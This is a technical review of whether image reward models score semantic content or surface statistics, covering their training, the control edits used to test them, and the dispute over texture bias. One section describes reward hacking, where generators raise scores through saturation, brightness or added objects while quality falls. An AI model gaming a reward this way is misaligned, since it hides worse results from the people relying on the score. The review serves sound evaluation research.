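# Whether learned reward models rely on low-level image statistics rather than semantic content

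## Image reward models, low-level statistics and semantic content

An image reward model, or scorer, is a neural network that takes an image, usually with the text prompt the image should illustrate, and returns a number meant to predict human preference. Researchers train scorers on records of people choosing between pictures, then use them to rate millions of images that nobody has time to look at. Most of those images come from text-to-image generators, programs that turn a written description into a picture.

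An image reward model gives each image a single score, which has to cover several kinds of judgement. Someone comparing two pictures for the prompt "a red mug to the left of a laptop" may reject one because its mug is blue or its laptop has two keyboards, or may simply prefer the brighter, crisper one. The model is trained on the choice without the reason, so its scores may follow semantic content or low-level statistics. Semantic content means which objects and scene an image shows, whether their parts and relations are right, and whether they match the prompt. Low-level statistics are properties such as brightness, contrast, saturation and texture that a program can compute from pixels or small neighbourhoods without recognising anything. A model that follows mostly low-level statistics may still agree with people much of the time. The difference starts to matter when a developer optimises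 images for the score, because brightness is much easier to change than anatomy.

### How a scorer learns from choices

Annotators see two images that generators produced for the same prompt c, and pick one. Call the chosen image A and the rejected image B. The scorer gives them the numbers r(A, c) and r(B, c), and a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952 turns the two numbers into a predicted probability of the choice:

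P(A over B | c) = σ(r(A, c) − r(B, c)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training lowers the loss −log σ(r(A, c) − r(B, c)), averaged over all pairs. Equal scores give each image a 50% chance of being chosen and a loss of 0.69. A lead of 2 for the chosen image corresponds to an 88% probability of that choice and a loss of 0.13, while a lead of 2 for the rejected image gives a loss of 2.13. The gradient has size 1 − σ(r(A, c) − r(B, c)), so misranked pairs change the scorer far more than pairs it already ranks correctly by a wide margin, which have little effect.

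*ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) uses this loss. Its annotators ranked four to nine images per prompt, and each ranking can be split into pairs. *Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) uses e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)), which equals σ(r(A) − r(B)) after dividing top and bottom by e^r(A). It also allows ties. When a user of its web application had no strong preference, the target is one half for each image, so the loss is lowest when the two scores are equal.

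The training loss depends only on the difference between two images' scores for the same prompt, so adding any quantity h(c) that depends only on the prompt c to every score leaves the loss unchanged. Human choices therefore don't determine the zero point of the scale for each prompt, which depends instead on the network's starting weights and architecture. *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (2022), which introduced the image generator DALL·E 2, provides the simplest example. Its scorer is a linear function on top of CLIP, a pair of networks that turn images and texts into vectors so that a picture and its caption are close together. Fitting the scorer to 15,000 human comparisons reduces to a logistic regression whose only input is the difference between the two images' vectors, so any constant added to both scores cancels.

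Published scores show this. In Xu and colleagues' tests, images by the generator Openjourney averaged 0.26 on prompts from real users and −0.05 on captions from MS-COCO, a collection of everyday photographs. The negative average doesn't mean that the second set of images is bad. Percentages can mislead too. *Human Preference Score v2* (Wu, Hao and colleagues, 2023) reports averages on animation prompts of 23.34 for GLIDE, the weakest generator tested, and 28.24 for Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0, the strongest. GLIDE's average is 83% of the top score, but subtracting 23 from every score would reduce that to 6% without changing any predicted choice. The gaps between scores do carry information. GLIDE trails Stable Diffusion 1.4 by about four points on those prompts, and annotators agreed with one another on 92% of comparisons between the two generators.

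The loss also does not specify why A should outscore B. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes this precise by splitting the score r(x, c) into two parts. The image-only part is the average of r(x, c) over many prompts c with the image x held fixed. The prompt-match part is r(x, c) minus that average. In an ordinary training pair, both parts differ between A and B, and the loss depends on their sum, so a scorer can lower the loss by improving either part. Su and colleagues also build pairs from one image and two prompts, only one of which is true of the image. The image-only part cancels in these pairs, so a scorer can lower the loss only by improving the prompt-match part.

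The image-only part of a score can reflect content as well as surface features. Whether a hand has five fingers, for example, is a matter of content, but it belongs to the image-only part for nearly every prompt. A scorer can also predict some human choices well without seeing the prompt. On Wu and colleagues' test set, an aesthetic predictor that never receives the prompt agreed with 76.8% of human choices, compared with 83.3% for their own scorer and 78.1% for one annotator predicting another. On Kirstain and colleagues' test set, an aesthetic predictor did no better than a random classifier. Wu and colleagues' set includes images from old and weak generators alongside images from strong ones, which probably makes general polish a good guide to the winner. Scorers that work very differently can therefore reach high accuracy on human choices, and that accuracy depends heavily on which images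 annotators had to compare.

### The scorers in use

The oldest design still in wide use is a small network on top of frozen CLIP image vectors. The best-known example is the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, from the non-profit LAION. In *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment*, Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) reconstruct how its maker built it. Unlike Bradley–Terry models, it predicts ratings on a fixed scale from 1 to 10. That scale is less consistent than it looks, because about 60% of the training images come from a photography competition site where people rated each photograph as an entry on a set theme, and ratings from different themes don't compare well.

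PickScore (Kirstain et al.) and HPSv2 (Wu et al.) fine-tune a large version of CLIP. Both score an image by the inner product of its vector with the prompt's vector, so image and text are combined only in the final step. ImageReward starts from BLIP, another vision-language network, and combines image and text features through cross-attention before a small network computes the score.

Newer scorers build on multimodal language models, which take images and text in one stream. *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) introduced a scorer of the same name that outputs a mean and a spread for each image instead of a single score. It averages the Bradley–Terry probability over the two images' score distributions, so doubtful annotations have less influence on training. Adding the same constant to both means still leaves that probability unchanged. *Unified Reward Model for Multimodal Understanding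 and Generation* (Wang, Zang and colleagues, 2025) introduced UnifiedReward, a language model trained with the ordinary word-prediction loss to write out its verdict, either a score for one image or a sentence naming the better of two.

| Scorer | Built on | Human data | What it learns to predict | Takes the prompt | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-Aesthetics | CLIP image vectors | ratings of 428,632 images | average rating, 1–10 | no | Taylor and colleagues |
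| PickScore | CLIP-H | 583,747 comparisons | choice or tie | yes | Kirstain and colleagues |
| HPSv2 | CLIP ViT-H/14 | 798,090 choices, test set included | choice | yes | Wu and colleagues |
| ImageReward | BLIP | 136,892 pairs | choice | yes | Xu and colleagues |
| HPSv3 | Qwen2-VL | 1.17 million comparisons | choice, with uncertainty | yes | Ma and colleagues |
| UnifiedReward | a vision-language model | about 236,000 samples, video included | written verdict | yes | Wang and colleagues |

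Sources disagree on one entry in the table, the base model of HPSv3. Ma and colleagues name Qwen2-VL, whereas Su and colleagues and *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) name the later Qwen2.5-VL. Anyone comparing HPSv3 with its base model to measure the effect of preference training needs to know which is correct.

The 2023 scorers are still in use. *Disagreement-Aware Distribution Matching Distillation for Few-Step Diffusion Models* (2026) reports PickScore, ImageReward, HPSv2 and an aesthetic score as measures of quality, and *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) trains generators against PickScore and HPSv2.1, an update of HPSv2. *Arena-T2I Hard* uses the newer HPSv3 and a 27-billion-parameter UnifiedReward 2.0. *HPSv3++* (2026) makes the score depend on how capable the generator is and how far its training has progressed. The paper's rationale is that the images a scorer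 receives change once a generator has begun to adapt to it. Findings about the older CLIP and BLIP scorers therefore remain relevant, but they can't be assumed to hold for the language-model scorers without new tests.

### Filtering, selecting, training

Besides measuring quality, scorers have three main uses. The first is data filtering. According to Taylor and colleagues, LAION ran its aesthetic predictor over 5.86 billion captioned images from the web and released the English-captioned ones that scored at least 4.5, about 1.2 billion, along with smaller sets at higher cut-offs, the smallest containing about 625,000 images that scored at least 6.5. Stability AI pre-trained the earliest versions of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, on this material. Filtering also affects later scorers. Ma and colleagues used an aesthetic predictor to choose the real photographs for HPSv3's training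 data, keeping the top 10% in each subject category, so some of one scorer's preferences carry over to the next.

In best-of-n selection, a generator produces n candidates for a prompt and the user keeps the one with the highest score. Kirstain and colleagues generated candidates by varying the starting noise and the wording of the prompt, then used several scorers to select among them. Human raters preferred PickScore's selection to the generator's plain output 71.4% of the time, and to an aesthetic predictor's selection 85.1% of the time. Every candidate comes from the generator, which limits how strange the selected image can be.

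Training the generator removes that limit. Su and colleagues give the usual objective as maximising the expected score minus β times the KL divergence between the new generator and the old one, which measures how far the new one's output has drifted. Reinforcement learning does this by trial and error. Because most scorers are differentiable, a developer can also use the gradient of the score to update the generator directly. Xu and colleagues do so at a randomly chosen late step as a diffusion model turns noise into an image, after finding that scores become informative only after about 30 of 40 steps. A less direct method uses the scorer to sort candidates into better and worse and trains on the resulting pairs, as *Follow-Your-Preference++* (2026) does for filling in missing parts of images. *ReNO* (Eyring, Karthik and colleagues, 2024) leaves the generator unchanged and adjusts only its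 starting noise, for up to 50 gradient steps per image.

The missing zero point matters for some of these jobs but not others. Best-of-n compares candidates for the same prompt, so the offset h(c) cancels. The offset doesn't affect training either, because it shifts the expected score by an amount that doesn't depend on the generator. Applying a fixed cut-off to images with different captions requires a common zero, which a Bradley–Terry scorer's training data don't provide.

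### A ladder of image information

An image contains several kinds of information that a score could depend on, listed below starting with those that need the least analysis. The example is a photograph of a red mug on a wooden table, to the left of a laptop.

1. Colour histogram: how many pixels have each colour, wherever they lie. The photograph has a certain share of bright red and a larger share of brown. Mean brightness, contrast and average saturation all follow from the histogram.
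2. Frequency spectrum: how much of the variation consists of slow changes across the frame and how much of rapid alternation between neighbouring pixels. The soft fall-off of light over the table counts as low frequency, the fine print on the laptop's keys as high.
3. Texture: regularities that repeat across small neighbourhoods, such as the grain of the wood.
4. Local shape: edges, corners and curves within a small region. The handle of the mug makes a C.
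5. Global arrangement: how the pieces lie relative to one another across the whole frame. The C joins the side of the mug, and the mug rests on the table without floating above it.
6. Object identity: the red thing is a mug and the grey thing is a laptop.
7. Match to the prompt: the picture fits "a red mug to the left of a laptop" and fails "a blue mug to the left of a laptop".

Unlike the others, the last rung can change while the image stays the same. Su and colleagues use this in their tests by comparing an image's scores under two captions, such as a correct one and one in which two objects have swapped attributes. Any difference in score can then only come from the captions and how they relate to the image.

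The lower levels can't be separated as cleanly, because each carries information about the ones above it. Large areas of green suggest a landscape, and fur suggests an animal even before its outline is clear. A scorer could often identify objects correctly from texture alone. In ordinary image collections the levels vary together, so a correlation between scores and saturation, for example, is weak evidence that saturation drives the score. Saturated pictures may also have better-drawn subjects. Researchers therefore use control manipulations, which are edits that remove or change one kind of information and preserve another. The bluntest is to shuffle individual pixels at random, which preserves the first level and destroys the rest.

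### Where "low-level" ends

The first three rungs are low-level by any definition, and the last two are semantic. A workable rule is that a property counts as low-level if a program can compute it without recognizing anything in the picture. Local shape is then mostly low-level, since a simple filter finds edges. Global arrangement can be either. A filter can measure whether a picture is symmetrical, but checking whether an arm grows out of the right shoulder requires recognizing arms and shoulders.

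The boundary between low-level statistics and semantic content is disputed for two reasons. First, a "small neighbourhood" has no fixed size, and a tile that holds only skin texture in a close-up can hold a whole face in a group photograph. Second, some properties that are easy to measure from pixels also mean something to a viewer.

Blur is the clearest example of a low-level change that can also alter content. It reduces high frequencies, which a program can measure in a line of code. Heavy blur also makes lettering illegible and faces unrecognisable, so a lower score for a blurred picture may reflect the change in the spectrum, the loss of recognisable objects, or both. Blur can also be part of the content, as when a soft background sets the sitter apart from the room in a portrait, or when the prompt asks for soft focus and a sharp image would be wrong. The amount of blur is a low-level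 statistic, but its effect on a score is low-level only if the content survives the edit.

Photorealism is harder to classify because it combines several properties, including fine texture and smooth gradients, shadows consistent with the light source, and recognisable subjects. Taylor and colleagues ran the LAION predictor on 81,444 works of visual art and found a strong bias towards realistic pictures. Realist works had a median score of 5.87, compared with 5.50 for cubist works and 4.96 for abstract expressionist ones. Of 214 street scenes by Edouard Cortès, 208 scored 6.5 or more, compared with one of 762 works by Picasso. Taylor and colleagues attribute the bias to the predominance of photographs in the training data, which is plausible. But impressionist paintings, whose visible brushwork looks nothing like photographic grain, had a slightly higher median than realist works, at 5.89.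 This suggests that the bias comes from subject matter or colour rather than photographic texture. The audit cannot separate those two explanations, because impressionists and realists both painted the landscapes, portraits and city views that the predictor rates highly. Determining whether the predictor relies on surface statistics or content here would require an experiment that varies style while keeping the subject fixed.

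### Three meanings of "relies on"

Even when the property is clearly specified, the claim that a scorer relies on it can mean at least three things. It can mean that the score is sensitive to the property, so it changes when the property changes and everything else stays the same. It can mean that the property is sufficient for a high score, even without the content that usually comes with it. Or it can mean that the property is necessary, so no image without it scores high.

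Three hypothetical scorers show how much these can differ. In each, m is the quality of an image's content and s is the appeal of its surface, both between 0 and 1, and a score of 3 or more counts as high.

| Scorer | Good content, poor surface (m = 1, s = 0) | No content, appealing surface (m = 0, s = 1) | Both good (m = 1, s = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3m + s | 3 | 1 | 4 |
| 4 × the smaller of m and s | 0 | 0 | 4 |
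| 4 × the larger of m and s | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The first scorer is sensitive to surface appeal, but surface appeal is neither necessary nor sufficient for a high score. For the second, it is necessary but not sufficient. The third could mislead an auditor. Surface appeal is sufficient for its top score, but altering the colours of good pictures would not change their scores, because their content already keeps them at 4. Measuring sensitivity on good pictures therefore gives little information about how the same scorer rates pictures with no content.

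The three claims also need different evidence. Testing sensitivity requires editing one property and comparing scores before and after, over many images, because an effect can reverse from one picture to the next. A single image without content shows that its surface properties are sufficient for a high score if it scores as high as good, intact images under the same prompt. This comparison is needed because a score of zero has no meaning. A counterexample can refute a claim of necessity, but no finite test can prove one because nobody can search all possible images.

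Sensitivity to low-level image statistics is not always a fault. The HPSv2 annotators were told to weigh aesthetic appeal as well as agreement between text and image, and people like some colours and contrasts better than others, so a scorer that ignored these properties would predict their choices less accurately. The problem is giving surface appeal too much weight relative to content. In the first toy scorer, a full gain in surface appeal makes up for losing a third of the content, and whether that is too much depends on what human judges would accept. Kirstain and colleagues found that, compared with CLIP before preference training, PickScore often favoured the more attractive image, sometimes even though it was less faithful to the prompt.

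### Reward hacking

Reward hacking occurs when optimisation raises a score while the quality it was meant to measure stalls or falls. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, define it slightly more narrowly, as optimisation of an imperfect proxy that worsens performance on the true objective. Eyring and colleagues use the term more loosely, for a scorer that gives a high score to an undesirable image. This looser usage blurs the useful distinction between a scoring error and its exploitation. A scorer can misjudge an image that no generator would produce, and the error does no harm until selection or training favours that image.

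Reward hacking occurs when the average score of a generator's outputs rises from one stage of optimisation to the next but the average quality that people care about does not. The rise in score is easy to check because the optimiser reports it. Checking quality requires a measure that does not share the reward model's weaknesses. Human judgement is the obvious candidate. A second reward model is a poorer choice when both come from similar base models. PickScore and HPSv2, for example, are both fine-tuned versions of the same size of CLIP.

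Of the three kinds of reliance, sensitivity is already enough to make hacking possible. If a generator trained against the scorer 3m + s can raise saturation more easily than it can correct anatomy, it will gain score by raising saturation. If the score keeps rising after people would prefer no more saturation, quality falls while the score climbs. Kao, Huo and colleagues (2026), in *AutoRubric-T2I*, name brightness, contrast and saturation among the features that generators can exploit in this way. They also show that generators can exploit content: after training against HPSv3, one added a person to a scene whose prompt asked only for a chef's hat and a snowball, and still scored highly. Evidence that a generator has hacked a scorer therefore does not by itself show which rung of the ladder it used.

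## What shuffling and scrambling remove and what they leave

Researchers commonly use five control manipulations to find out which level of image information a score depends on. None removes exactly one kind of information, and most also add something new to the image.

### The five edits

Pixel shuffling randomly reorders an image's pixels, keeping each pixel's red, green and blue values together. This preserves the colour histogram exactly but removes everything that depends on where pixels lie. Shuffling the three colour channels separately is worse, because it mixes the red of one pixel with the green of another and produces colours that were not in the photograph.

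The shuffle also adds noise. In a photograph, neighbouring pixels usually have similar brightness. If v is the variance of pixel brightness and ρ is the correlation between neighbours, the average squared difference between neighbours is 2v(1 − ρ). Shuffling brings ρ close to zero, which raises this difference to about 2v, a twentyfold increase if ρ was 0.95. A scorer may rate the shuffled image low because it is noisy, whether or not the loss of the mug and laptop affects the score.

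Patch shuffling cuts the image into a grid of equal tiles and rearranges them. The colour histogram again stays the same, as does everything inside each tile. The edit destroys the global arrangement, breaks every contour that crosses a tile border, and adds straight seams. Larger tiles preserve more of the original structure. On a 224-pixel image, a 2×2 grid gives 112-pixel tiles, which can hold a whole face, while an 8×8 grid gives 28-pixel tiles, which may hold an eye. With coarse grids, the effect also depends on the particular shuffle. A random rearrangement leaves one tile in place on average, however many tiles there are. In a 2×2 grid, that tile is a quarter of the image, and one shuffle in 24 on average leaves the whole image unchanged.

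Phase scrambling uses the Fourier transform, which writes the image as a sum of waves, each with an amplitude and a phase (where its crests fall). The edit keeps the amplitudes, randomises the phases and transforms back. This preserves the power spectrum, and therefore the average correlation between pixels at every distance. Edges disappear because an edge needs many waves to line up in one place. Lüdtke, Das and colleagues (2015) use phase scrambling in *A Generative Model of Natural Texture Surrogates* to find out how much of an image's more complicated structure its power spectrum already determines. The edit does not preserve the colour histogram. A sum of many waves with random phases has a bell-shaped spread of values, so a picture that was half black and half white comes out mostly grey. Pixel shuffling does preserve the histogram, so the two edits complement each other.

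Texture synthesis goes further up the ladder. The classic method, by Javier Portilla and Eero Simoncelli, measures a list of statistics on an image and then adjusts a field of random noise, step by step, until its statistics match. As Lüdtke and colleagues describe it, the list includes:

- the mean, variance, skewness and kurtosis of pixel intensity
- correlations between nearby pixels at several scales, which summarise the power spectrum
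- correlations between the strengths of edge-like filters at neighbouring positions, orientations and scales
- the relation between the phases of such filters at adjacent scales

Four scales, four orientations and a 7×7 neighbourhood give 655 numbers. A different field of starting noise gives a new picture with the same texture. The method suits uniform material such as grass or bark. If it were applied to the whole photograph of the mug, it would blend wood grain, keyboard and ceramic into one average texture that appears nowhere in the original. Lüdtke and colleagues worked on 64-pixel patches and discarded the less uniform half. They also point out that the list of statistics is incomplete, so some visible texture may be lost as well.

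Blurring removes detail and keeps the arrangement, the reverse of patch shuffling. A Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of σ pixels multiplies the amplitude of a wave with a period of P pixels by exp(−2π²σ²/P²). For σ = 2, a wave with a period of 32 pixels keeps 93% of its amplitude, a period of 16 keeps 73%, and a period of 4 keeps less than 1%. The bilateral filter, a variant, averages only over pixels of similar colour, so strong outlines stay sharp while fine texture disappears.

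| Edit | Colour histogram | Power spectrum | Texture | Local shape | Global arrangement | Adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel shuffling | kept | lost | lost | lost | lost | noise |
| Patch shuffling | kept | roughly kept for detail finer than a tile | kept inside tiles | kept inside tiles | lost | straight seams |
| Phase scrambling | mean and variance only | kept | partly kept | lost | lost | cloudy patterns |
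| Portilla–Simoncelli synthesis | four summary values | approximately kept | mostly kept | partly kept | lost | synthesis errors |
| Gaussian blur | mean kept, range narrower | fine detail lost | lost | coarse outlines kept | kept | soft focus |

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) measured some of these properties on 800 photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. After a 6×6 patch shuffle, edge similarity to the intact photograph was 0.21, while the paper's two measures of texture, local variance and high-frequency energy, both stayed at 1.00. The formulas for the texture measures cap them at 1, so they can't register any energy that the seams add, and the shuffle may be less selective than these scores imply. Gaussian blur was less selective even on these measures, reducing high-frequency energy to 0.31 of the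 original and edge similarity to 0.74.

### A worked example: tiles and patches

The vision encoder in HPSv2 is a ViT-H/14, a large vision transformer that divides its input into patches of 14 by 14 pixels. An image 224 pixels wide gives 16 rows of 16 patches, 256 in all. The encoder turns the pixels x_i of patch i into a vector and adds a second vector p_i that encodes the patch's position:

z_i = E x_i + p_i

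E is the same matrix for every patch. The later layers exchange information between these vectors and collect the result in one summary vector, which CLIP compares with the prompt.

When an image is shuffled in tiles of 56 pixels, each tile holds exactly 4×4 patches, and every seam falls on a border between patches. E receives the same 256 sets of pixels as before, and only their pairing with the position vectors changes. The same is true for tiles of 28 pixels, which hold 2×2 patches. Attention between patches doesn't otherwise depend on their order, so without the position vectors the summary vector would be identical before and after the shuffle. Any change in the score must therefore come from the position vectors, which makes a shuffle aligned with the patch borders a clean test of arrangement.

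Tiles of 32 pixels, by contrast, do not line up with the 14-pixel patches. Their seams fall at 32, 64, 96, 128, 160 and 192 pixels in both directions, and none of these numbers is a multiple of 14. Each seam cuts through a row or column of patches, so 156 of the 256 patches contain pieces of two or more tiles. The other 100 patches change too, unless their tile stays in place. Moving a tile by k places shifts its contents by 32k pixels, which is a multiple of 14 only when k is a multiple of 7, and no tile can move seven places in a grid seven tiles wide. When their tile moves, these 100 patches hold ordinary image content, but cropped differently from any patch in the original.

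| Tile size | Number of tiles | Patches per tile | Patches cut by a seam |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56 pixels | 16 | 16 | 0 |
| 28 pixels | 64 | 4 | 0 |
| 32 pixels | 49 | not a whole number | 156 of 256 |
| 16 pixels | 196 | not a whole number | 240 of 256 |

So two experiments described as "patch shuffling" may have tested different things. A lower score with 28-pixel tiles means the scorer depends on where patches lie, but with 32-pixel tiles the drop could equally come from the seams that now run through most patches. Running both helps separate these explanations. The smaller tiles break up the arrangement slightly more, so if the score falls much further with the larger ones, the damaged patches are the likely cause.

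The alignment holds only if the shuffle comes after the scorer's own resizing and cropping. If a 1,024-pixel image is shuffled in 32-pixel tiles before scoring, resizing shrinks the tiles to 7 pixels, and every patch mixes content from four of them. Tiles of 256 pixels shrink to 56, a whole number of patches, but resizing still blends the pixels on either side of each seam. Convolutional networks (CNNs), the older type of image classifier, can't be aligned with any tile size, because they slide small overlapping filters across the image and some filter positions always straddle a seam.

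### The dispute over texture bias

Most of what researchers know about these edits comes from image classifiers. In 2018 and 2019 Robert Geirhos and colleagues argued that CNNs trained on ImageNet recognise objects mainly by texture. They used style transfer to make pictures whose shape and texture conflicted, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin, and recorded how people and networks classified them. According to the summary in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (Doshi, Konkle and colleagues, 2025), people followed shape about 95% of the time, while a standard CNN such as ResNet-50 followed texture in 70–80% of trials. The finding became a standard reference for the view that image networks rely on surface features.

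Burgert and colleagues object that a conflict between cues shows which one a network follows when the two disagree, which may differ from how much it relies on each in an ordinary picture. They also point out that the elephant "texture" includes the animal's colour and parts of its contours, and that it covers more of the image than the cat's shape does because it fills the background too. Their last criticism is that the human participants answered by clicking on silhouettes, which may have biased them towards shape. Independent tests by Doshi and colleagues support the objection about backgrounds. When they tested 86 networks on versions of the pictures with the background texture masked out, the measured preference for shape rose substantially, although the objects' shapes were the same.

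Burgert and colleagues instead removed one feature at a time and measured how much accuracy remained. They used a 3×3 shuffle to remove global shape, a 6×6 shuffle to remove local shape, a bilateral filter to remove texture, and greyscale to remove colour. The test set had 50 photographs from each of 16 everyday categories. Twenty people saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose its category. The table gives accuracy as a percentage of accuracy on the unedited pictures.

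| | 3×3 shuffle | 6×6 shuffle | Bilateral filter | Greyscale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5 | 76.3 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2 | 27.6 | 79.5 | 92.4 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3 | 61.8 | 86.7 | 94.8 |
| Vision transformer trained on labels | 93.0 | 63.6 | 92.1 | 97.7 |
| CLIP vision transformer | 95.9 | 75.8 | 94.9 | 98.4 |

The basic ResNet-50 lost a fifth of its accuracy when the filter removed fine texture and almost three quarters when the shuffle broke the picture into 36 tiles. Burgert and colleagues conclude that such networks depend mostly on local shape. Modern training halved the accuracy loss without changing the architecture, so the dependence isn't built into CNNs. The same architecture also relied more on colour when trained on medical images and more on texture when trained on satellite images.

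CLIP is the most relevant model for scorers, since PickScore and HPSv2 are fine-tuned versions of it, and it came closest to people under every edit. But shuffling leaves much of an image's content recognisable. People still recognised nearly everything after a 3×3 shuffle, and three quarters of it from a glimpse after a 6×6 shuffle. A scorer that gives such pictures a decent score may therefore be responding to objects that are still there.

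Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, challenge the comparison between columns. A shuffle may reduce accuracy more than a filter because it destroys more of the information that distinguishes a dog from a cat. To account for this, they describe each picture by a very large set of handcrafted measurements, condense these into fewer dimensions and calculate J, the spread between categories divided by the spread within them. They define the damage done by an edit as 1 − J(edited)/J(clean). They also replace patch shuffling with a smooth warping of the image, because shuffling creates seams and mixes foreground with background. At equal damage, all five CNNs they tested kept less accuracy under blur than under warping, which again suggests that they rely on texture.

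That result shows that Burgert and colleagues' ranking depends on how strong each edit is, but the new measure has problems too. Jiang and colleagues fit their categories in up to 512 dimensions using only 800 pictures, then measure damage on edited copies of the same 800. With so many dimensions, a fit can separate categories partly by memorising individual pictures, so the index may reflect how far an edit moves a picture as well as how much category information it removes. Blur also softens outlines, so it isn't purely a texture edit. Comparing networks within a column of the table is safer, because they all receive the same edited pictures. These comparisons support the narrower claim that networks differ greatly in how much they depend on intact arrangement, and that CLIP is less affected by its loss than most classifiers.

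### Seams, and a control for them

Burgert and colleagues also tested whether the seams alone could explain the drop in accuracy. They shuffled a picture, copied the two-pixel-wide strips along the tile borders, and pasted those strips onto the unshuffled original, leaving it intact except for a grid of thin lines. If accuracy fell as far as it did after the full shuffle, the seams would explain the whole drop.

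| | Grid | Lines on intact picture | Full shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, basic training | 4×4 | 80.9 | 54.8 |
| | 8×8 | 54.0 | 6.9 |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 4×4 | 87.0 | 83.7 |
| | 8×8 | 55.4 | 34.4 |
| ConvNeXtV2, a recent CNN | 4×4 | 95.7 | 85.9 |
| | 8×8 | 91.1 | 34.7 |

The full shuffle always did more damage than the lines alone, so Burgert and colleagues are right that seams don't explain all of it. But their results also show that a shuffle doesn't test arrangement alone. For the ResNet-50 with modern training, lines on a 4×4 grid caused a loss of 13 points, and the shuffle caused a loss of 16. At 8×8, the lines caused a loss of 45 points, compared with 66 for the shuffle. For ConvNeXtV2 at 8×8, the losses were 9 and 65. The share of the loss that seams explain depends on the network, so nobody can assume it is small for a scorer without measuring it.

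The control may also overstate the effect, because each pasted strip creates two jumps in content, one on each side, while a seam in a shuffled picture creates only one. With an 8×8 grid, the strips also replace about 12% of the pixels.

The overlay also suits some encoders badly. In the ViT-H/14 example, shuffling 28-pixel tiles leaves the contents of every patch unchanged. Pasting the matching lines onto the intact image would change pixels in 252 of the 256 patches, a disturbance that this shuffle does not cause. For that encoder, aligned tiles already keep the seams out of the patches, so the overlay is useful only for tiles that cut through patches.

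### CLIP under finer shuffles

Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *What Does CLIP Learn for Regional Geolocalization?*, shuffled tiles within 2,000 pictures from Caltech101, a set of about a hundred object categories, and had an unmodified CLIP name the object. Accuracy fell from 89.7% on intact pictures to 78.6% with 64-pixel tiles, 61.4% with 32-pixel tiles and 33.9% with 16-pixel tiles. Their encoder uses 14-pixel patches, so all three tile sizes cut through patches, and at 16 pixels nearly every patch contains a seam. The drop therefore reflects both lost arrangement and damaged patches. Even so, 33.9% is far above the 1% expected from guessing, so pieces too small to show an object often still carry enough information to name it.

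Their main experiment bears more directly on scorers, because it compares CLIP before and after fine-tuning. The task was to tell which of eight parts of Los Angeles a street photograph came from. After a shuffle with 16-pixel tiles, the unmodified CLIP changed its answer for 12% of the photographs, and a fully fine-tuned version changed it for 43%. With 64-pixel tiles the figures were 5% and 17%. Part of the gap may arise because the unmodified model, which was right only 39% of the time, was giving a few stock answers that shuffling would rarely change. Lee and colleagues also used a single training run for each method and report no margins of error. Still, the result is reason enough not to treat CLIP's robustness to shuffling as evidence about PickScore or HPSv2. Fine-tuning on human preferences could have made the encoder more or less sensitive to arrangement, and finding out which would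 require testing the scorers themselves.

### Same pieces, different picture

Shuffling a photograph breaks up the picture, so a poor result may reflect that damage. Doshi and colleagues avoid this problem with visual anagrams, which are pairs of pictures made from the same 16 square tiles. For example, the tiles form a wolf in one arrangement and an elephant in the other. They generate each pair with a diffusion model, which estimates the remaining noise twice at every step from noise to image, once for each arrangement. They then rearrange the second estimate into the first layout and combine the two, so the tiles gradually come to suit both animals.

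There are 72 pairs, covering nine animals. A pair counts as correct only if the network names both animals correctly. Random guessing would do this about once in 81 pairs. Because the two pictures share their tiles, a network that only counts textures will tend to give the same answer for both and fail.

The scores varied widely. ResNet-50 solved 17% of the pairs. A vision transformer trained on ImageNet labels solved 24%, while a SigLIP transformer of the same size, trained on captioned images much as CLIP is, solved 78%. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the two transformers scored 76% and 75%. Ordinary accuracy is therefore a poor measure of a model's ability to use arrangement, and the same could be true of a scorer's agreement with human choices.

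Doshi and colleagues then looked for the mechanism in DINOv2, a transformer trained on images without labels, which solved 61% of the pairs. Its score fell sharply when they let each patch in the middle layers exchange information only with its nearest neighbours, but hardly changed when they blocked the neighbours and left the distant patches connected. In the final layer of EVA-CLIP, another strong performer, the representations of two pictures made of the same tiles were no more alike than those of two pictures made of different tiles. In ResNet-50, shared tiles still made the representations more alike at the end of the network.

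Here too, a network could rely on the seams, since the joins between tiles differ in the two arrangements. Doshi and colleagues checked this with BagNets, networks that can only process regions up to 9, 17 or 33 pixels across, which are large enough to cover a join but too small to cover an animal. BagNets reach 41–61% on ImageNet but solved only 1–6% of the anagrams, so local joins aren't enough to solve them, at least for networks of this type.

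The test has limits. Each pair accounts for 1.4 percentage points, so small differences between networks mean little. All the pictures are paintings of animals in one style. The two arrangements also don't give the networks quite the same tiles. The networks receive only the central 224 pixels of a 256-pixel picture, which cuts a quarter of the width off each outer tile, and different tiles are on the outside in each arrangement.

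Wen, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Does Resistance to Style-Transfer Equal Global Shape Bias?*, use texture synthesis to build a different test, the Disrupted Structure Testbench. Each trial shows an original photograph and two synthetic versions that have its texture but no coherent layout, and the task is to find the odd one out. People who saw the pictures for 0.8 seconds did so in 85.5% of trials, while guessing would give 33%. A network's choice is the picture whose final-layer vector is on average furthest from the other two.

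Wen and colleagues match Gram matrices from VGG, a network trained to recognise objects, instead of the Portilla–Simoncelli statistics. For each pair of feature channels, a Gram matrix multiplies the two activations at every position and adds up the products. The sum records which features occur together but not where. VGG's features include fragments such as eyes, so the synthetic pictures lose their layout but can preserve recognisable parts. This is a drawback here because the pictures haven't been reduced to low-level statistics.

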